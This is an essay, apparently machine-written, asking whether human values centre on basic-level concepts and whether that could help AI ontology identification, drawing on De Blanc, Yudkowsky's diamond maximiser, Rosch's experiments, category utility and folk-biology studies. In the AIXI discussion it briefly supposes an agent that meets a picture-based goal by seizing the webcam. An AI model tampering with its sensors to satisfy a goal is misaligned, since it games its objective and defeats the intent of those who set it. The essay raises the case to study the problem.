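# Do human values bottom out in basic-level concepts, and can ontology identification exploit that?

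## What is ontology identification, and what is a basic-level concept?

Any mind or program that plans ahead has a model that divides the world into things, properties and relations. Computer scientists call this division an ontology. Ontology identification is the problem of finding whatever in an AI's model corresponds to the concepts people used to state a goal, and of maintaining that correspondence as the model changes.

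In psychology, a basic-level concept is one at the middle level of generality that people prefer for naming and recognising things. For example, "chair" is a basic-level concept, while "furniture" is more general and "desk chair" is more specific.

The two subjects may be connected. The things people care about, such as children, homes and friends, may mostly sit at a middle level of description too, far above atoms and well below "entity". If so, someone searching an AI's model for human values would have some idea of where to look.

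### A goal that loses its object

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, De Blanc (2011) imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If quantum physics replaces the agent's classical model, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Because the goal was a function of atoms, the agent can't evaluate it with the new model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

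The usual example today is the diamond maximiser. In *Diamond maximizer*, the AI alignment theorist Yudkowsky (2015) asked how to specify a program that would create as much diamond as physically possible, given a computer of practically unlimited power. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. Yudkowsky chose diamond because its definition is so precise. If an attempt to specify "human flourishing" fails, the cause may be that the goal is vague, whereas any difficulty in specifying the diamond goal has another source.

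Two difficulties remain, according to *Ontology identification problem*, a page on Arbital, a website Yudkowsky started to explain alignment research. Programmers may not know what diamond ultimately consists of. Carbon has six protons and protons consist of quarks, but quarks could consist of something more basic. Even programmers who knew physics perfectly might not know which part of the agent's model represents diamond.

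The second difficulty is easiest to see with AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical idealisation of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI's hypotheses about the world are computer programs. Each program takes the agent's actions as input and predicts what the agent's sensors and reward channel will deliver next, and AIXI gives more weight to programs that predict well. The programmers can interpret the predictions, because these correspond to, say, the pixels of a webcam, but they have no similar way to interpret what happens inside the program. One program might simulate every atom in the room, while another might predict equally well by simulating a whole civilisation whose members make the predictions. There is no general rule for counting diamonds from the workings of an arbitrary program. The programmers can't solve this by asking for pictures of diamonds instead, because the agent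 could meet that goal by seizing the webcam and showing it pictures.

Suppose the programmers make the hypotheses readable by allowing only those that describe the world as atoms. Each atom is an object with a type number, 6 for carbon, followed by a list of the atoms it bonds to. The programmers can then measure diamond by counting the 6s whose list holds exactly four other 6s. This works until experiments reveal nuclei and quantum effects, because the agent cannot represent a universe of quarks. The simplest hypothesis left to it is a universe of plain atoms containing an enormous computer, which simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam. The agent in effect cares only about diamond whose carbon atoms have no parts, so it tries to maximise diamond in that imagined outer universe, and we can't predict what it would do in the real one.

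A sensible agent would instead decide that carbon atoms had always been six-proton nuclei, and would count those. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding, which means rewriting the goal so that its terms refer to the right things in the new model. De Blanc had already described one possible formal version. The goal is a function *U* that assigns a number to each state of the old model. A map φ translates states of the new model into states of the old one, so each new state *s* gets the score *U*(φ(*s*)). If the map is uncertain, it gives probabilities over old states, and the score is an average weighted by those probabilities. De Blanc chose φ, together with a second map in the other direction, so that each model could predict the other's behaviour and sensor readings as closely as possible.

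In the worked example, an agent believes that a corridor has four locations and wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, a simple search matched each new end to the corresponding old end, the new second location to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle location about evenly between the old second and third. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the right end and 0 to everywhere else, as one would hope.

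It helped that this agent could detect when it was standing at an end. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four locations, the same map would give full value to the fourth of the five and about half value to the middle one. The programmers may have meant "one step from the right end" or something else, and the map contains no information about which. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and computationally intractable for large models.

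Rebinding can also force choices that nobody had faced before. Carbon-14 has six protons, like ordinary carbon, and two extra neutrons. Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, but programmers who had never heard of neutrons could not have written that clause. (Arbital treats the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person as a case of the same kind.)

### Maps with several levels

No real agent could model the world atom by atom, so it would need what Arbital calls a multi-level map. The agent would know that an aeroplane consists of atoms, but it would think about wings when doing aerodynamics, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. It might face the rebinding problem long before it discovered new physics, if it found a more efficient way to represent diamonds. When Yudkowsky wrote about this, around 2015, nobody had proposed a formal theory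 of how to reason with probabilities over such a map, even with infinite computing power.

When several levels of description are available, a goal could be defined above the lowest one, in terms of "diamond" or "wing". It could then survive a drastic change at a lower level, as long as the agent can repair the connection between the levels. Pärnpuu (2016) argued in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* that how hard this repair is depends on the case. Water can be described as a collection of molecules or as a collection of hydrogen and oxygen atoms, and moving from one description to the other is simple because a bridge law connects them. A bridge law is a statement that connects two theories by using terms from both; the molecular theory of heat is another example. Pain is harder to connect to a lower level, because many different physical states can amount to pain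 in humans and other animals, and no single lower-level term covers them all.

One commenter on the Arbital page thought that the whole problem was an artifact of the toy example. Because diamond is so easy to define, people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees won't work for real goals. An agent that had learned from experience what a "programmer" is could presumably use the same learning process to work out what a programmer is under a new physics. This is a serious objection to the story about quarks, but a weaker one to the question of where the right concept is in a learned model. The commenter also granted that getting agents to care about things in the world at all is a real problem.

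### The three levels of a taxonomy

A taxonomy is a set of categories nested inside one another. Noba's textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts* gives the example of desk chair, chair, furniture, artifact, and object. Each category includes the ones before it, so a single item has many correct names, but people do not use them equally. Someone whose way is blocked by a chair will probably say "Move that chair", and hardly ever "Move that piece of furniture".

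"Chair" is a basic-level concept, "furniture" above it is superordinate, and "desk chair" below it is subordinate. Real taxonomies often have more than three levels, as Lake points out in *Taxonomic organization and the basic level*, so these terms describe a position relative to the basic level. A common explanation for why people prefer the basic level is that chairs have a lot in common with one another and little in common with tables or beds. Pieces of furniture share few features, while desk chairs are hard to tell from dining chairs. Eleanor Rosch and her students established the experimental basis for the idea in the 1970s.

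In psychology, the basic level is the middle level of a hierarchy of categories, with more specific categories below it. The word "basic" can mislead readers coming from the diamond maximiser, because in physics the basic things are the smallest.

A second and more important mismatch is that taxonomies sort things by kind, as when a desk chair is classed as a kind of chair, while the levels in Arbital's aeroplane example are mostly levels of composition, such as a wing and the atoms that make it up. A finding that people prefer "chair" to "furniture" therefore does not by itself show that they care more about chairs than about molecules. They plausibly do, but showing it would take separate evidence.

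### Two claims

We can connect these subjects using work from psychology, anthropology, ethics and alignment theory. This produces two claims that are easy to confuse.

A value concept is one that a person uses to represent what they care about, such as "child", "home" or "fairness". The value claim is that the concepts people ultimately care about cluster at a privileged level of abstraction.

The mapping claim is that such a regularity would help match an AI's internal concepts with human value concepts. In practice, the match would be a translator, a function that determines from the AI's internal state whether a given human concept applies.

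Either claim could be true without the other. People might care about things at the basic level while an AI divides the world into different categories, in which case knowing the human level would be of little use. Or basic-level concepts might be the easiest ones to find in an AI, and help us find others, even if people care most about fairness, which has no obvious place in a taxonomy.

Something like the mapping claim had already been proposed, without the part about levels. In *Concept learning for safe autonomous AI*, Kaj Sotala suggested that the brain forms its concepts by a relatively limited set of rules, so an AI using similar rules might learn similar concepts, including fuzzy ones such as well-being and rights. In *Concept Safety*, Sotala (2015) discussed a stronger hypothesis, that there is a best way to organise the data for a given task and kind of data, and that different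 learners will tend to arrive at it. (Later work on "natural abstractions" develops a related idea.) In the comments, Sotala conceded that the hypothesis also assumes that the same organisation is best for brain cells and digital computers, and that evolution has brought the brain close to it.

People's concepts do not always match, either. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that humans and AI systems have to share concepts before they can share values. Two people can picture different apples, one red and one green, and still understand each other. The paper notes that with "love" or "democracy", shared language and experience are often not enough for that understanding. This is a problem for the mapping claim, because many of the words people use for their values are more like "democracy" than "apple".

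### Three readings of "bottom out"

The claim that values "bottom out" in basic-level concepts can mean at least three things: that people use those concepts to say what they want, that the concepts predict what people choose, or that people's reasons end with them. Suppose a woman is buying a chair for her elderly father. If asked what she wants, she says "a chair". But her choice depends on the height of the seat and whether there are armrests, so a shop assistant who knew only that she wanted a chair would predict it badly. If someone keeps asking her why she wants it, her answers soon stop being about furniture. She wants her father to be comfortable, and she wants that because he is her father.

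The first reading concerns the level at which people state what they care about, which here is the basic level. On the second reading, values bottom out at the level that best predicts people's choices, which here is finer. The third reading concerns the level at which people's reasons stop, and hers stop at one particular man, who is an individual and not a category of any level. Evidence for one reading can easily be mistaken for evidence for another, especially since people's statements are much easier to collect than their choices or their final reasons.

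Some formal work supports the second reading. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) studies inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers what someone finds rewarding from how they act. The standard method assumes that the person plans with a correct picture of the situation. Suppose Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the only way to the bakery is through a building she wrongly believes is locked. She goes to the restaurant, and the observer concludes that she prefers it.

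Rane and colleagues' remedy is to jointly infer the person's rewards and the simplified picture the person plans with. They tested it on simulated walkers in small grid mazes. In the hard case, the walker did not realise that some blocks had a way through, so it reached its preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method confidently picked the wrong goal as the favourite, while the joint method picked the right one. The judgements of 100 people who watched the same routes were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

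This is good evidence that an observer can misread values by assuming the wrong concepts, but it does not favour any particular level of concept. Alice is mistaken about whether a door is open, and an observer could describe that mistake correctly in coarse or fine terms.

### Where the subjects already touch

Two older pieces of writing come close to connecting human values to a level of description. The first, a passage on the Arbital page, discusses the unease some people feel when they hear that reality is only atoms and the void, and wonder where that leaves love, free will or people. Arbital suggests that humans evolved a standard set of mental representations, along with desires that bind to them. For example, the brain has its own way of representing colours, and it represents other people by simulating them through empathy. A preference not to be embarrassed in front of others attaches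 to that representation of people. If someone pictures a friend as a cloud of atoms instead, the preference has nothing to attach to.

If this is right, human values are about concepts well above the level of physics, and people face the diamond maximiser's problem themselves. But the passage is a conjecture not backed by experiments, and it doesn't specify which level of a taxonomy desires attach to. It is equally consistent with a desire attaching to "person", "woman" or "my sister".

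The other piece, Yudkowsky's *Entropy, and Short Codes* (2008), does concern taxonomy but doesn't discuss values. It uses basic-level categories to explain why some words are short. If a system can be in one of four states, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, reporting its state with labels of equal length takes two binary digits each time. Giving the most common state a one-digit label, the next a two-digit label and the other two three-digit labels lowers the average to 1.75 digits. There are few short labels, so an efficient code uses them for whatever comes up most often. "Chair" has one syllable, "recliner" and "furniture" have three, and people talk about chairs more than about either. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people sit down in nearly all chairs with the same movements and for the same purposes, which is also true of recliners but not of beds and tables.

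How often people mention a thing is weak evidence of how much they care about it. Still, the essay ties the preferred level to what people do with things. A commenter extends this point, saying that "chair" is a natural category because chairs are useful to humans, and that a dolphin would find the category absurd. An AI doesn't sit on chairs either, so if it groups them together as people do, it probably learned to from human words and pictures.

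## What makes one level of description basic?

Most of the evidence that "chair" has a special status goes back to twelve experiments in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976). Rosch and her colleagues pointed out that the features of things are correlated. For example, creatures with feathers usually have wings, and you can usually sit on things that look like chairs. Some ways of dividing the world should therefore fit these correlations better than others, and they expected the basic level to fit best. They were arguing against the view that the world is a continuum, which each culture teaches its children to divide in its own way.

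### Attributes, movements and shapes

In the attribute study, 200 students listed attributes for 90 names in nine taxonomies, including furniture, tools and birds. Each student got nine names from the same level and had a minute and a half per name to write down every attribute they could think of. Twenty students saw each name, and an attribute counted if at least six of them listed it.

"Furniture" had 3 shared attributes. Its basic-level members (table, lamp and chair) averaged 9.0, and subordinates such as "kitchen chair" averaged 10.3. The step down from "furniture" therefore adds six attributes, and the next step adds about one. Seven judges then checked the lists, and the researchers changed a count only where all seven agreed. After these changes, "furniture" had no attributes, while the basic level averaged 7.0 and the subordinate level 7.8. The final list for "chair" included legs,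 a seat, a back and the fact that you sit on it. "Kitchen chair" added nothing to that list, while "living room chair" added "large", "soft" and "cushion".

Musical instruments, fruit, tools, clothing and vehicles showed a similar pattern, although it was weaker for vehicles. In the judges' version, cars, buses and trucks averaged 11.7 attributes and narrower types such as "sports car" averaged 16.8, so there was still a lot to learn below the basic level. (For trees, birds and fish, the jump came one level higher than expected, at "tree" and not at "oak".)

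The levels also differ in the kind of attribute people list. Across the six taxonomies of artefacts and fruit, only ten attributes remained at the superordinate level, and seven of them were general functions, such as fixing things. The psychologist Murphy notes that people may define categories like "tool" and "toy" almost completely by function. *Objects, Parts, and Categories* (Tversky and Hemenway, 1984) found that people list many parts at the basic level.

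For the movement study, Rosch and colleagues asked another 200 students to describe, in as much detail as possible, the muscle movements they make when using each object. A movement counted as shared only if at least four students described the same body part doing the same thing at the same point in the sequence. "Furniture" had 1 movement in common, while its basic-level members averaged 11.7 and their subordinates 12.3. These results support Yudkowsky's remark that people sit down in nearly all chairs in the same way.

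Both of these studies relied on words, so the researchers also compared shapes. They traced the outlines of 64 pictures, four for each of 16 basic-level categories, adjusted them to the same size and laid them over one another. In 15 of the 16 categories, a picture overlapped more with others of its own category (one shirt with another) than with pictures from other categories in the same superordinate (a shirt with a shoe). Pictures from the same subordinate category overlapped even more, but this increase was much smaller.

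They then drew the average of two outlines and asked students what it was. When both outlines came from the same basic-level category, such as chair, students named it correctly 78% of the time. When the outlines came from different kinds of furniture, clothing, vehicle or animal, students could identify the superordinate category only if one of the original objects was still recognisable.

### What people call things

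In the naming study, students wrote names under pictures of 54 objects, and 1,595 of the 1,618 names were at the basic level. The set of pictures a student saw made almost no difference to the level of the names. Some students saw only one picture from each superordinate category, so "furniture" would have been enough to identify the chair. Others saw all 54, so "chair" did not distinguish the kitchen chair from the living-room chair.

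The students knew other names they could have used. People tested from the same student population made no mistakes with superordinate names and very few with the subordinate names of artefacts. Word frequency doesn't explain the result either. In nine of the 15 cases with usable word counts, the superordinate name was more common in written English, but students still avoided it.

Other experiments also found an advantage for the basic level. Students took 535 milliseconds to confirm that a picture matched a basic-level name, 591 for a superordinate name and 659 for a subordinate one. Three-year-olds asked to find the two pictures "that are alike" among three were right 99% of the time when the pair was, say, two cats, but 55% when it was a cat and a fish.

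The agreement between so many different measures is impressive, but Rosch and colleagues chose taxonomies that were likely to be tidy. They left out food, for instance, because it cuts across too many other classifications, and they kept only objects for which all five judges named the same superordinate. They also limited their claims to concrete objects. Sitting down is what a chair is for, but a piece of paper isn't a cheque because of the hand movements people make with it, and "democracy" has no shape or movements. The results therefore don't cover value concepts such as "fairness".

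### Three measures that don't work

Rosch and colleagues proposed that the basic level is where cue validity is highest. The cue validity of a feature *f* for a category *c* is P(*c*|*f*), the probability that something with the feature belongs to the category. Wings, for example, are a good cue that something is a bird. The cue validity of a whole category is the sum of the cue validities of its features. This sum was meant to quantify the idea that chairs have a lot in common with one another and little with tables.

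If cue validity is a probability, it can never be higher for a category than for a more general one that contains it. Every robin is a bird and every bird is an animal, so a thing with wings is at least as likely to be an animal as a bird, and at least as likely to be a bird as a robin. The same is true of every feature, so no level can score higher than the top one. Rosch and colleagues saw this problem and replied in a footnote that their measure was not a true probability, since it ignored how common the categories were. But they didn't give an exact formula that would make the basic level score highest.

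Category validity is the reverse probability, P(*f*|*c*), the probability that a member of the category has the feature. A robin is more likely to fly than a bird is, because birds include penguins. P(*f*|bird) is an average over all the kinds of bird, so unless every kind is equally likely to have the feature, at least one must score higher than "bird" does. Category validity therefore tends to favour the most specific categories, though other kinds score below the average. *Information, Uncertainty, and the Utility of Categories* (Gluck and Corter, 1985) averaged category validity over all the categories at each level of some artificial taxonomies, and the averages didn't distinguish the levels.

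In 1983 Gregory Jones suggested multiplying cue validity, P(*c*|*f*), by category validity, P(*f*|*c*). General categories have low category validity and specific ones have low cue validity, so a category in between could have the highest product. Jones assigned each feature to the category with the highest product for that feature, and considered the category with the most assigned features to be basic.

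Corter and Gluck (1992), in *Explaining Basic Categories*, found that this approach failed on real data. They used the feature lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments from Rosch's study, as published by Tversky and Hemenway. Each taxonomy had three basic-level categories, which gave nine test cases. Jones's method ranked the superordinate first in all nine, and simply adding up the products did so in seven. The reason is that everything in the fruit data is a fruit, so P(fruit|*f*) is 1 for every feature. A feature that only grapes have therefore adds to the score of "fruit" but not to the score of "apple". Corter and Gluck also objected that nobody had given a reason for multiplying the two quantities instead of combining them another way.

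### Category utility

Corter and Gluck started instead from what categories are for. On their account, a category is useful if knowing that something belongs to it helps you guess the thing's features, and we can calculate how much it helps.

Suppose 60% of the newspapers in a population have pictures on the cover, and someone has to guess whether a particular newspaper has one without seeing it. Experiments suggest that people match probabilities, guessing "yes" about 60% of the time, even though always guessing "yes" would be more accurate. The guess doesn't depend on the actual newspaper, so the probability that the guesser says "yes" and is right is 0.6 × 0.6, or P(*f*)².

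Now someone tells the guesser that the newspaper is a tabloid, and 90% of tabloids have pictures on the cover. The guesser says "yes" 90% of the time, and the probability of a correct "yes" rises to 0.9 × 0.9, or P(*f*|*c*)². The gain is 0.81 − 0.36 = 0.45. It only arises when the newspaper really is a tabloid, so we multiply by the probability of that, P(*c*). Adding up the gains for all features gives the category utility:

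CU(*c*) = P(*c*) × Σ [P(*f*|*c*)² − P(*f*)²]

In Corter and Gluck's example, 33% of newspapers are tabloids, and one of the two features is black ink, which all newspapers have. The ink contributes 1 − 1 = 0 to the utility of "tabloid", because you could predict it without knowing that a newspaper is a tabloid. The other feature contributes 0.45, so the utility is 0.33 × (0 + 0.45), or about 0.15.

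A category scores high on this measure if it is common and its members share features that are rare elsewhere. "Furniture" is common but its members share few features, while "kitchen chair" has predictable features but is rare. The sum has to include features that no member of the category has, which lower the category's score. Corter and Gluck's published figures for fruit can be reproduced only if those features are included.

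Gluck and Corter's 1985 paper also gives a version of the argument that uses information theory instead of guessing. In this version, a category's utility is the amount by which it reduces uncertainty about the features. The two versions nearly always rank categories in the same order.

### How well does it predict the basic level?

Category utility was highest for the basic-level category in all nine cases on the lists for fruit, furniture and musical instruments. The basic-level furniture categories averaged 1.54, compared with 0.84 for the subordinate categories and 0 for "furniture".

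But the superordinate automatically scores 0, because if the population consists only of furniture, nobody learns anything from hearing that an object is furniture. Corter and Gluck therefore repeated the test after doubling the population by adding an invented superordinate that shared no features with the real one. The basic level now scored highest in only five of the nine cases. It still did so for all the furniture and for guitars and pianos, but "musical instrument" scored higher than "drum", and "fruit" scored higher than "apple", "peach" and "grape". When the invented category shared two of the features of fruit, "apple" and "peach" scored highest again. So the measure can identify the basic level, but the answer partly depends on what else is in the population, and there is no obvious rule for choosing the population.

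Tests with invented objects are cleaner because people have no earlier experience of them and no familiar words for them. Gregory Murphy and Edward Smith taught people names for 16 drawings of fictitious tools at three levels, from the most specific (bottom) to the most general (top). People confirmed middle-level names fastest, in 678 milliseconds, compared with 723 at the bottom and 879 at the top. Corter and Gluck calculated that category utility was also highest in the middle, at 0.47. However, the bottom and top had almost equal values (0.30 and 0.31), so category utility would not have predicted that people were so much slower at the top than at the bottom.

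Joachim Hoffmann and C. Ziessler designed three taxonomies of eight drawings each, with the top level intended to be basic in one, the middle level in another and the bottom level in the third. People were fastest at the intended level in all three. Category utility was highest at that level in two of them, but tied between the top and middle levels in the taxonomy where the top was basic. A version that also counts what you learn from hearing that something is *not* in the category correctly predicted the basic level in all three. The basic level therefore does not have to be in the middle, though it usually is in everyday taxonomies because of how features happen to be distributed.

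### A toy taxonomy

Suppose eight animals form four kinds of two animals each, and the kinds form two groups of four animals each. Each group has *t* features that all its members share and no other animal has. Likewise, each kind has *m* features of its own, and each animal has *b*.

A group contains half the animals, so P(*c*) is 1/2. Each of its *t* features has probability 1 inside the group and 1/2 overall, so it contributes 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. Each of the other group's *t* features contributes 0 − 1/4 = −1/4. These contributions sum to *t*/2, and multiplying by P(*c*) gives *t*/4. The same calculation for the other features and levels gives the formulas in the table. The last two columns show the results for two sets of values of *t*, *m* and *b*.

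| Category | Category utility | 1, 6, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group | *t*/4 + *m*/8 + *b*/16 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
| One kind | *t*/8 + 3*m*/16 + 3*b*/32 | 1.34 | 0.97 |
| One animal | *t*/16 + 3*m*/32 + 7*b*/64 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

The kind scores highest if most of the features distinguish one kind from another, and the group does if most of them distinguish the groups. More exactly, a kind scores higher than a group when 2*m* + *b* is greater than 4*t*. A single animal scores higher than its kind only when *b* is greater than 4*t* + 6*m*, so it needs a great many features of its own. Adding up Jones's products instead gives *t* + *m* + *b* for a group and *t*/2 + *m* + *b* for a kind, so the group scores higher however large *m* is, as long as the group has any features of its own.

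The two columns could describe the same eight animals. One observer might know six features that set each kind apart, while another might know only two of them but more about the groups. Each would be right about which categories best predict the features they know. The best level therefore depends on both the animals and the features the observer knows. This matters for the mapping claim because an AI that records different features from the ones people notice could have a different best level, even if it used the same formula.

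The formula also treats all features as equally important. Corter and Gluck acknowledged this and said it would be straightforward to add weights. Suppose the one feature that distinguishes each group in the first column is something people care about a lot, such as whether its members are dangerous. If that feature has more than 3.25 times the weight of any other, the group scores higher than the kind. So even for someone whose basic level is the kind, the most useful category for predicting what they care about may be at another level. This is a problem for any argument that infers the value claim directly from the basic level.

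### Where do the features come from?

All these calculations start from a list of features, and that list may not be neutral. In 1976, Rosch and colleagues accepted that different species perceive different attributes. Dogs, for example, must perceive smells that people can't. But they held that once an observer can perceive wings and feathers, it is a fact about the world that the two occur together.

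Rosch was less sure in a later chapter, *Principles of Categorization*, because some of the attributes the students had listed seemed to presuppose the categories they were supposed to explain. It is hard to see what a "seat" is without already knowing about chairs. A piano is "large" for a piece of furniture but small compared with a building, so calling it "large" assumes that it has already been classified as furniture. "You eat on it", which students listed for tables, makes sense only to someone who knows what people do. Rosch suspected that cultures define attributes partly in ways that make their existing categories look distinct.

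If so, the attribute study is partly circular, because people who already think in terms of chairs will list features that chairs share. The shape study is less open to this objection because a computer measured the overlap between outlines, although people still chose which pictures to compare. The experiments with invented objects avoid much of the problem because the experimenters decided which features went together. They show that the distribution of features is enough to make one level easier to use, but they can't show that any other observer would notice the same features in the real world that people do.

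Rosch and colleagues thought it was a universal principle that people form categories which differ from one another as much as possible. But they expected the resulting basic-level categories to vary with the environment and with what people know about it.

### The 2026 account

In *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory*, MacLellan, Singaravadivelan and colleagues (2026) keep Corter and Gluck's idea but change how it picks out a level. They assume that evolution has adapted human thinking to its environment, and propose that a well-adapted mind would learn categories that have as much mutual information as possible with the features of what the person experiences. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the category reduces uncertainty about the features. They also assume that people keep a whole taxonomy, whereas John Anderson, in an influential 1991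 theory, assumed that people sort things into a single set of separate categories.

They built the theory into a version of Cobweb, a program that Douglas Fisher designed in 1987. Cobweb sorts examples one at a time into a tree of concepts. At each branch it can add the example to an existing concept, create a new concept, merge two concepts or split one, and it chooses whichever option improves the categories most. To predict a missing feature, the new version averages the predictions of up to 100 concepts from different parts of the tree, rather than relying on a single level, and gives more weight to the concepts that are more informative about the example.

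The program reproduced several well-known results about how people classify things. In one simulation, it learned to sort descriptions of fictional people into two clubs. Like human participants, it did best on the most typical members of each club, even though it had never seen them before. In another, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's confidence, compared with 0.91 for Anderson's model. It also misclassified exceptions at first and learned them later, as people do, but this depended on an adjustable parameter. At low values, the program classified the exceptions correctly from the start.

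None of these simulations tested the basic level. Lian, Varma and MacLellan (2024) report in *Cobweb* that earlier studies found basic-level effects in the program, but those studies used older versions. MacLellan and colleagues have also not yet tested how much the taxonomy and the use of mutual information each contribute.

The change matters because mutual information alone does not favour a middle level. Splitting categories more finely can never reduce the total information they give about features. Total category utility follows the same pattern in the toy taxonomy. In the case where the kind level came out as basic, the total is 2.13 for the two groups, 5.38 for the four kinds and 5.88 for the eight single animals. The kinds come first only if we divide each total by the number of categories, as Corter and Gluck did when they averaged over each level. This division penalises extra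 categories, which makes it a rough version of what Rosch called cognitive economy, the principle that a category system should give the most information for the least effort.

A mind that keeps every level and blends their predictions doesn't need to choose one, so a theory of this kind must explain the basic level differently. *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation* (Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan, 2026), a paper mainly about image-generating AI, defines an item's basic level as the most distinctive concept on its path down the concept tree, from the most general concept to the most specific. A concept is distinctive if, on average, it makes the features of its members much more probable than they would otherwise be.

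Cobweb calculates probabilities as if it had already seen a few extra examples with every possible value of each feature, so a concept based on one sighting makes only weak predictions. Without these extra examples, the most distinctive concept in the toy taxonomy would always be the single animal, because it predicts its own features perfectly. With one extra example per value and one sighting of each animal, the distinctiveness in the first case is 6.2 bits for a group, 11.0 for a kind and 6.4 for an animal. The kind scores highest again, this time without any division by the number of categories. The extra examples matter less as sightings accumulate, and once the program has seen each animal eleven times, the single animal scores highest. Two learners with the same features and the same objective could therefore settle on different levels because one of them had seen more.

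## Do different cultures privilege the same level?

If the best level for sorting things depends on which features someone knows, people in a rainforest and people in a city should prefer different levels for plants and animals. Anthropologists who study folk biology, the everyday classification of living things, have evidence that seems to count against this prediction. In the 1960s they began to agree that unrelated peoples classify plants and animals in taxonomies with similar structures. One of them, Brent Berlin, argued that the same level stands out in the taxonomies of all traditional societies.

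### Berlin's ranks

Berlin called the levels of a folk taxonomy "ranks". The anthropologist Scott Atran explains in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science* (1998) that there are five.

| Rank | Animals | Plants | Usual kind of name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | animal | plant | often none |
| Life form | mammal | tree | one simple word |
| Generic species | dog | oak | one simple word |
| Folk-specific | poodle | white oak | two parts |
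| Folk-varietal | toy poodle | swamp white oak | three parts |

"Poodle" and "tabby" break the naming pattern. This tends to happen with groups that have long mattered to a culture.

Generic species make up most of the groups in any folk taxonomy. Berlin called them "folk generics". Atran prefers "generic species" because the scientific distinction between genus and species means little to people who know the wildlife of only one region, where most conspicuous genera have a single species. Some generic species belong to no life form, such as maize for the Maya and the cassowary, a large flightless bird, for the Karam of New Guinea.

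A rank is a class of groups, not a group of organisms. Termites, pigs and lemon trees are far apart in the taxonomy but have the same rank, and people can expect some of the same things of each. For example, members of each group breed with one another and not with outsiders.

Atran claims that the ranks are universal but the groups that fill them are not. The Itzaj Maya, who live in the Petén rainforest of Guatemala, divide mahogany into red and white, although the red kind looks no redder. They find it more beautiful because of its deeper grain, and Atran thinks they call it red because the Maya associate that colour with the east wind, which brings rain. An outsider could have predicted that any division of mahogany would come one rank below it, but not that the Maya would make this one. Similarly, the Maya at first called wheat "Castilian maize", while European colonists called maize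 "Indian corn". Both peoples classed the new plant as a folk-specific of one they already knew.

According to Atran, only living things have ranks. Artefacts have a hierarchy, since a chair is a piece of furniture and a car is a vehicle, but "chair" and "car" don't share a rank the way "oak" and "robin" do, because there is no "artefact species" about which people have general expectations. Not everyone agrees. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran cite a 1976 attempt to rank artefacts, and say that their main claims don't depend on whether artefacts have ranks.

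If Atran is right, it isn't obvious what "the same level" means outside biology. "Home", "child" and "fairness" don't belong to one taxonomy, so anyone who claims that they share a level needs another way to compare them, such as Rosch's measures.

People don't fit the scheme well either. Atran suggests that we recognise animals and plants by species but other people as individuals. It mattered a lot to our ancestors which person would share food, but hardly at all which lion might eat them. This is speculation about evolution, but it fits the example of the woman buying a chair for her father, because her reasons ended with one particular man.

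### The puzzle of "tree" and "fish"

The students in Rosch's experiments treated "tree" and "fish" as basic, although Rosch had expected "maple" and "trout". This was a problem for Berlin's idea, which the experiments were partly designed to test. The students listed 11 shared attributes for "bird" and an average of 14.7 for kinds of bird one level down, a smaller increase than the one from "furniture" to kinds of furniture. Rosch's prediction held only for very familiar animals, such as dogs and chickens. In a later study, American students on a nature walk had no name but "tree" for 75% of the tree species they saw.

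Berlin and Rosch both thought that the preferred level reflects real gaps between natural groups. But the gap between oaks and maples is the same whoever looks at it, so it can't explain the disagreement. In 1978 the anthropologist Janet Dougherty proposed that the disagreement comes from familiarity. As people lose contact with nature they forget the details, and their basic level moves up from "oak" to "tree". If so, people who live close to nature should prefer a lower level than city people do.

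### The Itzaj and Michigan experiment

In *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997) tested this prediction with inferences instead of names. Someone who learns that tabbies eat fish might reasonably conclude that all cats do, but not that all mammals do. If one level is especially informative, people should readily extend facts up to that level and be much more cautious about extending them further.

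The participants were 12 Itzaj, aged 50 to 80, and 21 people aged 17 to 25 who had grown up in Michigan and answered an advertisement in a campus newspaper. Each Itzaj answered 53 questions and each Michigan participant answered 56. In each question, the researchers stated a made-up fact about a whole group and asked whether it also held for a wider group. For example, if all black vultures can get a blood disease called "eta", can all other birds get it? If the participant said no, the researchers asked whether a few other birds could get it or none could.

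The Itzaj questions involved only diseases with nonsense names, while the Michigan questions also involved proteins and enzymes. In each question, the first group could have any rank from varietal to life form, and the second could have any higher rank up to kingdom, giving ten combinations.

In both populations, inferences became much weaker just above the generic species. People were more willing to extend a fact from red squirrels to squirrels than from squirrels to mammals. But their confidence was limited even for inferences up to the generic species. When the Itzaj reasoned from a folk-specific to its generic species, they answered "all" 49% of the time.

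The researchers also calculated how much of the variation in people's answers depended on the rank of the wider group. They compared three places where a break might occur.

| Possible break | Itzaj | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Between kingdom and life form | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Between life form and generic species | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| Between generic species and folk-specific | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The break above generic species is by far the largest for both groups. Dougherty's account still gets some support, because the life form matters more for the Michigan participants and the folk-specific matters a little for the Itzaj. (The Michigan figure of 0.2% is not statistically significant.) But these effects are small and don't change where the largest break falls. *Does rank have its privilege?* (Coley, Medin and Atran, 1997) reported a companion study that found the same drop among 15 Itzaj and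 among its American participants.

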